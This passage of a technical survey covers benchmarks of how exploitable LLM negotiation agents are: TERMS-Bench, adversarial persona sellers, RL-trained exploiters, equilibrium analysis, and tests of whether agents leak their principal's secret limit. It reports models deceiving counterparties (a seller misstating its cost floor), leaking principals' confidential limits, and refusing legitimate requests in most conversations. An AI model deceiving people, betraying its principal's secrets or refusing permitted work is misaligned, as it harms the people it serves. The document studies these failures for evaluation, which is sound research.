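In the 1,200 bargains where a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 kept the largest share of the surplus, 0.694, and GPT-4o-mini the smallest, 0.189. GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in only 52% of these bargains. Zhang and colleagues also ran three simple programs that concede a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. All three kept more than GPT-4o-mini, between 0.273 and 0.387.

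The other twelve models closed at least 95% of the possible deals, but their surplus shares ranged from 0.522 to 0.694. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro ranked first of all the models by deal rate, at 99.9%, but had the lowest surplus share of these twelve.

Most agents earned least against the adversarial family. Noise did much less harm, and the stochastic family was not especially difficult. Every agent lost surplus when messages were informative. The messages must have caused this loss, because each informative family has a counterpart with the same pricing settings. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 lost the most, so the best bargainer on the panel was also among the most sensitive to tone.

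The researchers repeated the test for 11 of the models with real products and price histories from Amazon. The loss from informative messages shrank for all 11, perhaps because a product's reference price was a more reliable guide than the other side's manner.

### Splitting the gap to the best possible policy

Zhang and colleagues call their nearly optimal policy the oracle. It starts with a probability for each combination of limit, urgency and stance, and updates them by Bayes' rule after every move. It also receives the tone of each message as a label, while a real agent has to infer the tone from the text. GLM-5.1 came closest of the models, with 76.8% of the oracle's earnings.

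To find out what causes the gap, the researchers reran bargains with extra information. In one version the agent received the exact probabilities for the counterparty's type in every round. In another it was simply told the type. Suppose a buyer keeps 26 unaided, 27 with the probabilities and 31 when told the type, while the oracle keeps 34. The gap of 8 then splits into three parts:

34 − 26 = (27 − 26) + (31 − 27) + (34 − 31).

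The buyer lost 1 through poor inference and 4 because the evidence left the type uncertain. The other 3 is lost even when the buyer knows the type, and the researchers attribute it to control, meaning the choice of what to do with the information.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
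| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

(The parts add up to 100%, which supplies the last figure for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 and the middle one for GPT-4o-mini.)

GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from being told its opponent's type, so better guesses about its opponents wouldn't help it much. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the oracle once it knew the type. The oracle's coarse steps may be part of the reason, but the oracle also has to infer the type, which the model had been told. Part of the "uncertainty" component is therefore a loss that no agent could avoid without being told the type, so not all of it reflects faults a developer could fix.

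The agents also had to report their beliefs about the counterparty in each round. For every leading model, the errors in these beliefs stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds. Grok 4.20 made the most accurate guesses of the 13 models but came ninth in surplus.

### What these counterparties cannot exploit

The gap to the oracle is the agent's regret against this panel. Because of two features of the formulas, this regret differs greatly from the amount a profit-seeking counterparty could take from the agent.

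The formulas use the agent's offers but not the rest of what it says. If a buyer opened every conversation by announcing that it would pay up to 100, no seller on the panel would charge it more as a result. An agent also cannot gain anything by being persuasive.

The sellers also keep coming down. Consider the buyer who gives in at the deadline and loses 39 of the 40 to a seller who has worked this out. Suppose the same buyer holds at an offer of 61 against a neutral TERMS-Bench seller who opens at 100. The seller's tenth price, after nine reductions of 26%, is

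60 + 40 × 0.74⁹ ≈ 62.70.

The buyer accepts and keeps about 37. Even an aggressive seller from the adversarial family would come down to about 68. So a buyer with a weakness that could cost it nearly the whole surplus would look excellent on this panel, because it waits before giving in, and the panel's sellers lower their prices while it waits.

The name "adversarial" therefore refers to a manner and a pricing rule, and the family does not adapt to the agent it faces. This is not a flaw, because the benchmark is meant for diagnosis.

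### Sellers who beg, insult or refuse

A panel of language models can at least respond to what the agent writes. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) built an early example, NegotiationArena, around three games: exchanging resources, dividing a sum of money, and buying and selling. They kept one player as an ordinary GPT-4 and told the other, also GPT-4, either to fake desperation and beg or to be sly and to insult and humiliate its opponent. Each pairing played each game 80 times, and feigned desperation raised payoffs by 20% against the ordinary GPT-4.

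Tests against a panel should measure average payoff rather than win rate, as the cunning player's results show. When dividing $100, it got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner, while an uninstructed second player almost never did. Yet its average payoff was about the same as the uninstructed player's, around $49, because its insults sometimes ended the talks and left both players with nothing.

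Bianchi and colleagues also found a weakness that a panel of skilful opponents would not reveal. In one game, GPT-4 offered a fair split and the weaker GPT-3.5 replied with an impossible proposal. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice, but by the end it was offering most of its money. The researchers suggest that an attacker could make such errors on purpose. The models in this study are long out of date, but a confused counterparty is easy to add to any panel.

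Liu and colleagues used similar characters in April 2026 to test the buyer they had trained by reinforcement learning. The seller was Qwen3-30B, which the buyer had also trained against, with a sentence or two added to its instructions. The begging seller was desperate and pleaded at every turn, the insulting seller threatened and swore, and the unyielding seller praised its own position and refused almost every offer. Each buyer bargained four times over each of 128 products not used in training, with up to six messages from each side. The reward, as in training, was the buyer's share of the surplus, with a penalty of −1 for exceeding its budget or breaking the format.

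The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. The last row comes from a separate test in which GPT-5.4 played the seller without any special character. The buyer's and seller's shares add up to 1 in every deal, so subtracting the buyer's reward from the proportion of deals closed gives a rough estimate of the seller's earnings. This estimate is not in the paper, and it is slightly too high because of the occasional penalties.

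| Seller | Trained buyer: reward | Deals | Seller's share | GPT-5.4 buyer: reward | Deals | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.766 | 92% | 0.15 | 0.402 | 92% | 0.52 |
| Begging | 0.695 | 77% | 0.07 | 0.380 | 89% | 0.51 |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.227 | 64% | 0.41 |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | 40% | 0.28 | 0.026 | 7% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 75% | 0.34 | 0.182 | 91% | 0.73 |

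(For the insulting and unyielding sellers, the paper's main text gives GPT-5.4 lower rewards, 0.126 and −0.001, than the appendix figures used here. The trained buyer's figures agree.)

The trained buyer earned more than GPT-5.4 from every seller, the result Liu and colleagues emphasise. They also say that general-purpose models show "artificial empathy" towards the begging seller. GPT-5.4's results give little support for this, since it earned 0.380 from the begging seller and 0.402 from the ordinary one, a difference within the margin of error.

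The unyielding seller did the buyers the most harm, but it closed only 7% of its deals with GPT-5.4 and earned almost nothing. That is close to refusing to trade, which a useful definition of exploitability must not count as exploitation. None of the three hostile sellers earned more than the ordinary seller against GPT-5.4. Against the trained buyer, the insulting and unyielding sellers earned more than the ordinary seller, while the begging seller earned less than half as much.

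The GPT-5.4 seller with no assigned character gained the most from both buyers. A tester looking for exploitation would therefore learn more from one capable seller than from three playing characters. Unlike a trained exploiter, however, even this seller had no chance to practise against the buyer it faced.

### The worst case over a mixture of opponents

A deployed agent will meet a mixture of counterparties in proportions that nobody knows beforehand. Suppose a panel has three members, and a buyer's average share of the surplus is 0.6 against the first, 0.5 against the second and 0.2 against the third. The developer expects them to make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the market. The expected share is

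0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.49.

If the proportions could take any value, the worst case would be 0.20, the score against the third member. A weighted average can't be lower than the smallest score in it, and it equals that score when the third member makes up the whole market. So the worst case over all mixtures of a finite panel is the score against the worst member, and it doesn't depend on the developer's estimates of the proportions.

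This is usually too pessimistic, because it assumes the developer knows nothing about the market. A compromise is to allow only some mixtures. The set of mixtures under consideration is called an ambiguity set, and the worst-case surplus is the lowest average over that set. One simple choice allows no member's weight to grow by more than a stated factor. If that factor is 2, the third member can make up at most 40% of the market. The second could then go up to 60%, which fills the rest, and the worst case is

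0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38.

The same figure is also the average over the worst half of the developer's expected bargains, ranked from the worst counterparty to the best. That half consists of the third member's 20% and the second member's 30%, so its average is (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.38. With a factor of 5, the average would cover the worst fifth. Financial risk managers call this calculation expected shortfall.

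The choice of factor can change which of two agents looks safer. Agent A in the table is the buyer above, and agent B keeps 0.45, 0.45 and 0.40 against the same three panel members.

| Largest factor by which a weight may grow | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the expected mixture) | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.435 | 0.435 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 5 (any mixture) | 0.20 | 0.40 |

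Agent A is better if the developer trusts the estimated proportions to within a factor of 1.5, and agent B is better if they could be off by more. No theorem determines which factor is right. A company with years of sales records might be able to justify using 1.5, but one launching an agent in an open marketplace can't, since dishonest sellers may arrive in large numbers once they hear that the agent is easy to exploit. Publishing the whole column would let readers choose the factor.

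### Who chooses the panel

Worst-case surplus depends even more on who is in the panel. Adding a member can lower the worst score but never raise it, so a developer who reports only that score has a reason to keep the panel small and easy to bargain with. A critic has a reason to add difficult members. A single seller who never trades brings every agent's worst case down to 0, and the unyielding seller brings it close to 0.

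Scores are easier to interpret when each is printed next to the most that any policy is known to earn against the same panel member. For rule-based counterparties, this figure comes from the oracle. For language models, the best result among all the agents tested is a rough substitute. The unyielding seller, for example, left little for any buyer, since the trained buyer earned only 0.117 against it. GPT-5.4's 0.026 is therefore less poor than it looks on its own, though somewhat more was available.

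The paper on TERMS-Bench makes the benchmark's formulas and nearly all of its settings public. This makes the benchmark reproducible, but a developer could also use them to train an agent to hold its offer and wait for prices to fall. The agent's score would rise even if it had not become a better bargainer. To guard against this, someone other than the developer could choose the panel before testing starts and keep some members secret.

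### Errors in the tail

Worst cases are harder to estimate than averages because they depend on fewer bargains. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 bargains in the expected proportions, so that the three members get 500, 300 and 200, and the buyer's share has a standard deviation of 0.3 across bargains. The overall average then has a standard error of 0.3/√1,000, or about 0.009. The worst case with a factor of 2 uses only the worst half of the bargains, so its standard error is 0.3/√500, or about 0.013. The worst member's score rests on 200 bargains and has a standard error of about 0.021. If that member made up only 1% of the market, it would get 10 bargains and the standard error would be about 0.095, which is too large to be useful.

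Giving every member the same number of bargains fixes most of this, because the tester can apply the market weights afterwards. With 333 bargains each, the standard error of the worst member's score falls from 0.021 to 0.016, while that of the weighted average rises only from 0.009 to 0.010. TERMS-Bench divides its bargains equally among six families. Its 95% margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6's overall share is ±0.014, so the margin for a single family should be about √6 times as wide, or ±0.034.

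Picking the lowest of several noisy scores also makes the agent look worse than it is, just as picking the luckiest of 100 sellers exaggerates an exploiter's gain. If an agent earned the same from all six families, the lowest of the six measured scores would fall about 0.02 below the true figure on average. The same remedy applies, which is to run a fresh set of bargains against the panel member that gave the agent its lowest score.

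The tester must also decide how finely to divide the panel. The adversarial family's score is an average over aggressive, neutral and conciliatory counterparties, so it can hide very poor results against one of them. Scoring each stance separately can reveal such a weakness. It gives 18 groups instead of six, and the lowest group score can only fall or stay the same. But only 5% of the adversarial family is conciliatory, which leaves about 10 feasible bargains in that group, so a low score there may be due to chance.

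### Opponents outside the panel

More bargains make all of these estimates more precise, but they add no information about a counterparty outside the panel. Every mixture in the ambiguity set gives such a counterparty zero weight. Suppose a fourth seller uses a phrase that makes agent B pay its full limit. Agent B's scores against the other three would not change, and its worst case would still be 0.40. GPT-4.1 would have had a similarly clean record as a seller if Bergemann and colleagues had left o3 out of their panel of buyers.

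Some evidence suggests that rankings carry over to new conditions better than scores do. When Zhang and colleagues switched to Amazon products, the order of the 11 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The counterparties' formulas stayed the same, however, so this shows only that the ranking holds for new goods and prices. Liu and colleagues changed the opponent, replacing Qwen3-30B with GPT-5.4 as the seller. The trained buyer still came first and GPT-5.4 second among the buyers, but both earned only about half as much as before. The untrained version of the buyer went from roughly breaking even to a reward of −0.274, mainly because it exceeded its budget in 32% of bargains, up from 10%. A panel can therefore give a developer some help in judging which of two agents is better, but its scores are a less reliable guide to how much an agent could lose against a different seller.

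Even describing the same task differently can expose new failures. GPT-4o-mini never broke its limit on the main panel, but when Zhang and colleagues gave it the role of a merchant, with a resale value, delivery costs and overheads to take into account, 32.6% of the deals it closed lost money.

Whenever a search finds a profitable exploiter, the tester can add it to the panel permanently and run every later version of the agent against it. This is an easy way to catch an old weakness that has come back, but not to find a new one.

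## Comparisons with equilibria and among sets of agents

An agent's score on a panel depends on who is in the panel. What rational players would earn in the same bargain, according to game theory, seems a more neutral standard. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) took this approach when much of the research compared language models with people. Free-text bargaining has too many equilibria to give one answer, so a tester has to choose a reference point or change the rules until theory predicts a single outcome.

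### The side that knew less earned more

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses an even split of the surplus as its main reference point. Its game repeats Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-offer game for up to six rounds, with both sides sending a message and a price at the same time. The goods are ten cheap groceries, such as rice and bananas, and the buyer's limit is always above the seller's.

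Each of five models bargained with itself 320 times, 80 in each of four conditions: both sides knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each side knew only its own. A side that didn't know the other's limit knew the range it came from. The table gives the seller's share of the surplus minus the buyer's, so a negative number means the buyer got more.

| Model | Both informed | Buyer uninformed | Seller uninformed | Neither informed |
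|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.04 | −0.41 | +0.36 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.13 | −0.41 | +0.29 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.08 | −0.33 | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.00 | −0.19 | +0.33 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.30 | +0.19 |

With every model, the uninformed side took more of the surplus. In the bargain over a surplus of 40, Claude Sonnet 4.6's results imply an average price of about 71.60 when the buyer was uninformed and 87.30 when the seller was uninformed. An even split would be at 80. Miceli-Barone and colleagues point out that theory predicts the reverse. They think the uninformed side opened with an extreme price and the informed side conceded towards it.

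The theory they cite describes other games, in which the informed side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer or the two sides move in turn. When offers are simultaneous, as in the Nash demand game, any price between two public limits is an equilibrium price, so no split in the first column of results could count as a departure from equilibrium. The even split comes from the Nash bargaining solution, which rests on conditions such as symmetry between the players rather than on best responses.

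The averages also can't show which model bargains best. Averaged over the buyer and seller roles, all five models earned about half the surplus, within 0.01 of one another. This is expected when a model bargains with itself and closes nearly every deal, because whatever its buyer gains, its seller loses.

GPT-5.2 also rated the conversations on two scales from 0 to 4. On the honesty scale, 1 means misleading without technically lying and 2 means withholding information without misleading. When only one side was informed, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. On the credulity scale, 2 means weighing the other side's claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. The uninformed side averaged between 2.25 and 2.69. One Claude Opus 4.7 seller, whose loaf of bread cost it $1.32, claimed it couldn't go below $2.30 and got that price.

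Across the experiment, though, the informed side was dishonest but earned less, while the uninformed side earned more despite being somewhat credulous. A tester who took credulity as a sign of exploitability would have judged the more successful side to be exploitable.

### An unchanged buyer against a trained seller

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained sellers against a buyer whose policy stayed fixed, which comes close to an exploitability test. Both sides started as Qwen3-8B, a small model, with reasoning switched off. The researchers used two reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and CISPO. They rewarded the seller for its share of the surplus and gave it nothing if the bargain failed. The buyer didn't know the seller's limit.

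Against the untrained seller, this buyer kept 63.1% of the surplus and looked like the stronger side. Against the seller trained with CISPO, the buyer's share averaged −2.9%, because the average deal price was slightly above the buyer's limit. The table gives the changes on a surplus of 40.

| Training method | Seller's earnings | Buyer's earnings | Share of deals closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +12.5 | −20.4 | −13 points |
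| CISPO | +7.4 | −26.4 | −28 points |

The CISPO seller did more harm, but the GRPO seller gained more. Under definitions (b) and (c), the GRPO seller is therefore the exploiter to report, with a gain of 12.5 and a loss to the buyer of 20.4. (These sizes are approximate. The loss minus the gain should equal the surplus given up in lost deals, but the published figures don't quite fit together.)

The buyer's credulity score rose by 0.46 against the GRPO seller but hardly changed against the CISPO seller, even though the CISPO seller cost the buyer more. Much of the buyer's losses may have come from prices rather than persuasion. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained one shared policy to play both roles. In one published example, the seller politely proposes finding a mutually agreeable deal while asking $7.00 for a bag of salt, and the buyer pays $6.50, above its limit of $6.17.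 A seller that could send only prices might have done as well, but the study didn't include one.

Training the shared policy against itself didn't produce an even split either. With CISPO, prices moved in the seller's favour when the seller was the uninformed side, and the share of surplus realised fell from 90% to 83%.

### When delay costs money

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* uses a game with a sharper prediction. A buyer and a seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Each unit costs the seller 30, and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low, and the seller thinks each equally likely. Every round of delay multiplies each side's payoff by a discount factor that both sides know.

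Costly delay can narrow many equilibria down to one. Suppose the two sides in the bargain over 40 know each other's limits and take turns making offers, with no last round. Each round of delay multiplies the buyer's payoff by 0.4 and the seller's by 0.9. Let x be the share of the surplus that the buyer keeps when it makes the offer, and y the share that the seller keeps when it does. The seller accepts anything worth at least as much to it as waiting a round and making its own offer, which is 0.9y. The buyer likewise accepts 0.4x. So

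x = 1 − 0.9y and y = 1 − 0.4x,

which gives x ≈ 0.156. An impatient buyer who makes the first offer keeps 6.25 of the 40. Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982 that this kind of game has only one equilibrium in which nobody relies on threats they wouldn't carry out.

When demand is hidden, the study compares the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response at every point in the game, given its beliefs about what it can't see, and those beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The researchers calculated one equilibrium for each condition. On average, the equilibrium players agree after 1.25 rounds.

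Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained against a copy of themselves, in 2,160 bargains overall. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus, but took an average of 2.98 rounds. After losses from delay, they kept 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. Weaker models sometimes accepted contracts that lost money for one side. This happened in 19.2% of bargains in the lowest of three capability tiers, 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the highest. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 36.2%.

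The language models also divided the surplus more evenly than the equilibrium does. A buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 facing a seller with 0.9 gets about 13% in equilibrium, but the language-model buyers kept 40.2%. With the factors reversed, a buyer gets about 91% in equilibrium, but the language-model buyers kept 70.9%. The impatient buyers therefore got 27 points more than in equilibrium, because the sellers didn't press their advantage.

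### Why distance from equilibrium isn't exploitability

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, compares language models with equilibrium play and tests them against rational and adversarial opponents. It concludes that the models are exploitable, reporting that they concede too much, give way to anchoring and pressure, and often reach inefficient outcomes. The games are auctions, markets and public goods games with calculable equilibria, so the results are only indirect evidence about free-text bargaining. The abstract gives no figures.

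Public goods games show why the comparison with equilibrium needs care. Suppose four players have 10 coins each, and a fund doubles whatever they put in and divides it equally among them. Each coin returns only half a coin to the player who gave it, so in equilibrium nobody gives anything and everyone ends with 10. If all four give everything, they end with 20 each. If only three do, the fourth ends with 25 and those three with 15 each. The three givers are as far from equilibrium as the rules allow, and a selfish player can exploit them, yet they earn more than in equilibrium.

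An agent can also match a benchmark exactly and still be easy to exploit. When GPT-5.5 bargained with itself and both sides knew both limits, it split the surplus almost evenly, but that result doesn't show what it would have accepted from a tougher seller. The counterparties' skill therefore affects how weak an agent appears. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) covers more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models and finds that stronger agents take more from weaker ones.

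The supply-chain study has a clear example of a weakness that self-play hid. Its researchers paired the three companies' flagship models with one another in both roles. Each cell below gives the buyer's share of the surplus. (The 59.1% follows from the reported averages.)

| | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro buys | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
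| Qwen3-Max buys | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

As a seller, GPT-5.2 kept 62.1% against itself but only 40.9% against Qwen3-Max, because GPT-5.2 was not a very demanding buyer. When Qwen3-Max played itself, the buyer got 91.4%, which could reflect a strong buyer or a weak seller. The other pairings suggest both, since Qwen3-Max did best of the three models as a buyer against every seller and worst as a seller against every buyer.

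*When LLM Agents Negotiate* instead describes Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in mixed pairings, with an average of 66.7% as a buyer. That average includes bargains with Qwen3-Max, a soft seller. Qwen3-Max's own average in mixed pairings leaves that seller out, and Qwen3-Max got more than Gemini-3-Pro as a buyer when both faced the same sellers.

### A game among the agents

The nine cells can also be treated as a game in which one company chooses a model to buy for it, another chooses a model to sell for it, and each wants the largest share. Qwen3-Max is the best buyer whichever model sells, and GPT-5.2 is the best seller against it. That pair is the table's only equilibrium, meaning that neither company could do better by switching to another of the three models.

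Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey more than twenty years of research that builds such games from simulations. For bargaining agents, the method works like this:

1. Choose a set of buyers and a set of sellers. A model with a particular prompt counts as one strategy, however complicated its behaviour.
2. Run many bargains for every pair and put each side's average earnings in a table.
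3. Find the table's equilibria, which may include random mixtures of agents.
4. Calculate each side's regret, counting only the agents in the table as alternatives.
5. Estimate how much the results could change by chance.
6. Add new agents, perhaps exploiters trained against the current ones, and repeat.

Each side in the bargain over 40 can be played by a flexible or a firm agent. Two flexible agents always trade at 80. When a firm agent meets a flexible one, the price moves 10 in the firm agent's favor, but one bargain in ten fails. Two firm agents trade at 80 in only a tenth of their bargains. Each cell in the table gives the buyer's average earnings and then the seller's.

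| | Flexible seller | Firm seller |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible buyer | 20, 20 | 9, 27 |
| Firm buyer | 27, 9 | 2, 2 |

A firm buyer and a flexible seller are in equilibrium because switching alone would lower the buyer's payoff from 27 to 20 or the seller's from 9 to 2. A flexible buyer and a firm seller are in equilibrium for the same reason. In a third equilibrium, each side picks one of its two agents with equal probability. Against such an opponent, a flexible agent earns (20 + 9) ÷ 2 = 14.5 on average and a firm one earns (27 + 2) ÷ 2 = 14.5, so neither side gains by favouring one. The buyer earns 27, 9 or 14.5 depending on the equilibrium, so anyone who builds a payoff table still needs to say which equilibrium is the benchmark.

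When both agents are flexible, each side has a regret of 7, because it could earn 27 instead of 20 by becoming firm. If the class of sellers contains only the flexible and firm sellers, and the flexible one is the benchmark, the seller's 7 is also the counterparty's gain. The buyer would lose 11, more than the seller would gain, because a tenth of the surplus would be lost in failed bargains.

### How many bargains the table needs

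The averages in a real table contain sampling error. If earnings vary between bargains with a standard deviation of 12, the average of 100 bargains has a standard error of 1.2, and the difference between two cells has a standard error of about 1.7. Sampling error is very unlikely to reverse a difference of 7. If the true difference were 2, the agent with the lower true average would appear to earn more about 12% of the time, and the tester could report the wrong equilibrium.

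Bootstrapping shows how much such errors matter. For each cell, a computer draws 100 bargains at random from the 100 that took place, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. It then finds the equilibria and regrets of the new table. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the regrets gives an approximate margin of error. The tester should also calculate the original equilibrium's regret in each new table, because its regret in the original table is zero by definition, even if the equilibrium arose by chance.

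*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) gives an upper bound on the gain from switching strategies, instead of an estimate. If every payoff in the estimated table is within ε of its true value, a player at an equilibrium of that table can gain at most 2ε by switching. The switch appears to gain nothing, but the table may understate the payoff after it by up to ε and overstate the payoff before it by up to ε.

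They also calculate how many samples this takes. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the table contains K of them, then all are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ when each cell has

n = ln(2 ÷ (1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K))) ÷ (2ε²)

independent samples. (The printed formula omits the 2 inside the logarithm, but the paper's worked figure includes it.) In the two-by-two table, K is 8. If neither side ever accepts a loss, earnings run from 0 to 40, and an error of 1 corresponds to ε = 0.025. For 95% confidence, the tester needs about 4,600 bargains in each cell, and can then say that nobody gains more than 2 by switching to the other agent in the table.

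With 100 bargains per cell, the same formula gives an upper bound of 13.6 on the gain, which is too loose to be useful here. Bootstrap margins are usually much narrower because the formula doesn't take into account how widely results vary within the permitted range. Tuyls and colleagues found the same problem in a three-by-three table for six-card Leduc poker. They had 100 samples per cell and would have needed about 886,000 to get every payoff within 0.05 chips with 95% confidence.

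### Strategies missing from the table

As with a panel, this guarantee doesn't cover strategies outside the table, however many bargains are run. Suppose a third seller invents a rival bidder. It always gets 94 from the flexible buyer, earning 34, but earns an average of only 5 against the firm buyer. When both original agents are flexible, the seller's regret rises from 7 to 14. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, the original seller averages 14.5, while the new one would average (34 + 5) ÷ 2 = 19.5. The pair's regret therefore rises from 0 to 5, although neither policy has changed.

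For a fixed pair of policies, adding a strategy can raise regret but never lower it, because a longer list of alternatives can't have a smaller maximum. If the new seller had earned less than 27 from the flexible buyer, the regret of 7 would have stayed the same. This holds only while the opponents are fixed. A new strategy can also change the table's equilibrium, and an agent's regret may be lower against the new equilibrium than against the old one.

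The Leduc table shows how large the omission can be. Its equilibrium pairs two strategies from early in a program's training, when the program was still learning which moves were legal and incurred penalties for illegal ones. The first player loses an average of 2.26 chips a hand. By never betting and folding to every bet, that player would lose at most the one chip each player puts in at the start. Switching to this simple strategy would therefore gain the first player at least 1.26 chips a hand. More samples would have made the table's equilibrium more certain but no better in the full game.

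Adding a strategy sometimes leaves an equilibrium intact. Wellman and colleagues simulate auctions in which three bidders each bid 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item is worth to them. In the only equilibrium, everyone bids 30% and earns 51.5. A bidder who switches to 50% earns 44.2. When the researchers added a 40% bid, a bidder who switched to it earned 50.5, 1 less than by staying at 30%, so the equilibrium held. The table has no row for a 25% bid, which might earn more.

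Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* to study agents that negotiate how to divide a set of items. Their table included nine language-model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and simple rule-based agents. They measured regret, the players' combined earnings, and whether either player would have preferred the other's items, and they estimated errors by bootstrapping. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the lowest exploitability and the best balance between combined earnings and fairness. Prompts with more strategic advice reduced obvious mistakes, so a model with a new prompt should count as a new strategy.

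Tough, a rigid strategy rather than a more capable language model, exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models of the time. A table of only the nine language-model variants might not have revealed them. The low exploitability of o3-mini and GPT-4o was likewise measured only against the opponents in the study.

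## Tests of whether an agent leaks its private limit

A seller who knows that the buyer will pay up to 100 can ask for 100 and refuse to move. Testing whether an agent leaks its limit does not require training an exploiter or building a table of rival agents. An agent can leak its limit by stating it outright or by making offers from which the other side can work it out. Neither kind of leak necessarily costs the agent money. A buyer that states its limit loses nothing if the seller ignores it, so a tester has to measure the statement, the inference and the cost separately.

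### Catching an agent that states its limit

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, a test with 75 scenarios in which an agent represents a person, called the "principal", and usually talks to somebody who wants something the principal would refuse. Another language model plays that counterparty. In one scenario, the agent is selling a used car for $15,000. The owner would accept $12,000 but has told the agent not to reveal that she has a minimum, and the buyer opens by asking for the lowest price she would take.

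Each secret comes with a list of alternative wordings. A program searches the agent's messages for them, and a language model looks for paraphrases. Two more language models judge whether the agent harmed its principal in other ways. These other ways matter because an agent can weaken its position without naming a number, for instance by telling the buyer that the owner seems "pretty motivated". (Li works at Pine AI, a company that sells agents for disputes such as bill negotiation.)

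*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) uses fixed rules instead of judges to detect leaks. (This is Dylan Liu of Stanford, not the team that trained a buyer by reinforcement learning.) Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, plants distinctive strings (canaries), such as an account balance or a licence number, in the agent's private notes. If a string appears in a message to the counterparty, the agent has disclosed that fact.

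Canaries don't work for a price limit, because a buyer can offer 100 without revealing that 100 is the most it would pay. Liu therefore counts a limit as disclosed only if the number appears in the same sentence as wording about limits or authority, such as "the lowest we can accept is $425", and doesn't repeat the counterparty's own offer. In one episode, an agent running on Gemma-4-26B asked an internet provider for a $165 credit, then added that its client would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145. The client's real limit was $145, and she received a credit of that amount.

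This rule can miss a limit spread over two sentences, or one phrased as "ten more than your last offer". It can also record a leak when nothing has leaked. If a buyer always announces a limit of 100, whatever its real limit is, a seller who knows this learns nothing from the announcement, but the rule still counts a disclosure whenever the real limit is 100. Liu did not check the detectors by hand.

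### Who gave the limit away

SovereignNegotiation-Bench has 1,764 scenarios, covering refunds, rent, salaries, used goods and other everyday matters. Liu ran 17 open-weight models on 1,435 of them and kept the rest for development. The models stated the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of episodes. Sixteen of the 17 stated the limit more often than they broke it, so an agent that reliably stays within its limit may still reveal it.

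The highest figures are probably partly due to the instructions. The sample prompt that Liu published tells the agent not to mention an inheritance but doesn't tell it to keep the price limit secret. The prompt in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) does forbid agents to reveal their limit. But an explicit reminder may not be enough. Liu had one model, Qwen3.5-9B, use a checklist before every action to see whether its message revealed the principal's "limits or bottom line". The share of episodes in which it disclosed a limit, weakness or sensitive fact fell only from 54% to 49%. Liu also ran the models with reasoning switched off or set low and did not include the leading commercial models.

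Leaks were rarer in PrincipalBench, where the agent is told in its briefing what to keep secret. Nine of the 13 models that Li and Shi tested leaked a secret in 12% of conversations on average, and in 18% on scenarios written after the researchers had finished developing their methods. The corresponding rates for three others, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B, were 3% and 1%, but these three failed to carry out legitimate requests in 67% and 82% of conversations. In one scenario, which contains no secrets, a colleague asks for a sourdough recipe that the principal wants to share, so the agent can fail only by being unhelpful.

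Qwen3.5-27B stated its limit in 33% of Liu's episodes, although it was among the models that hardly leaked in PrincipalBench. The two tests differ in their secrets, instructions and counterparties, so a leak rate from one is weak evidence of how the same model will behave elsewhere.

### Agents that keep the secret by not dealing

An agent can get a perfect leak rate by refusing to trade, a weakness shared by several definitions of exploitability. Liu included a rule-based "hardball" agent that never concedes. It disclosed nothing, and the counterparty walked away in 97% of scenarios. The counterparty is programmed to leave if, from the fifth turn, the agent twice in a row proposes something far beyond what the counterparty could accept. On a scale where 0 is a deal at the principal's limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful agent could reach, hardball averaged 0.02.

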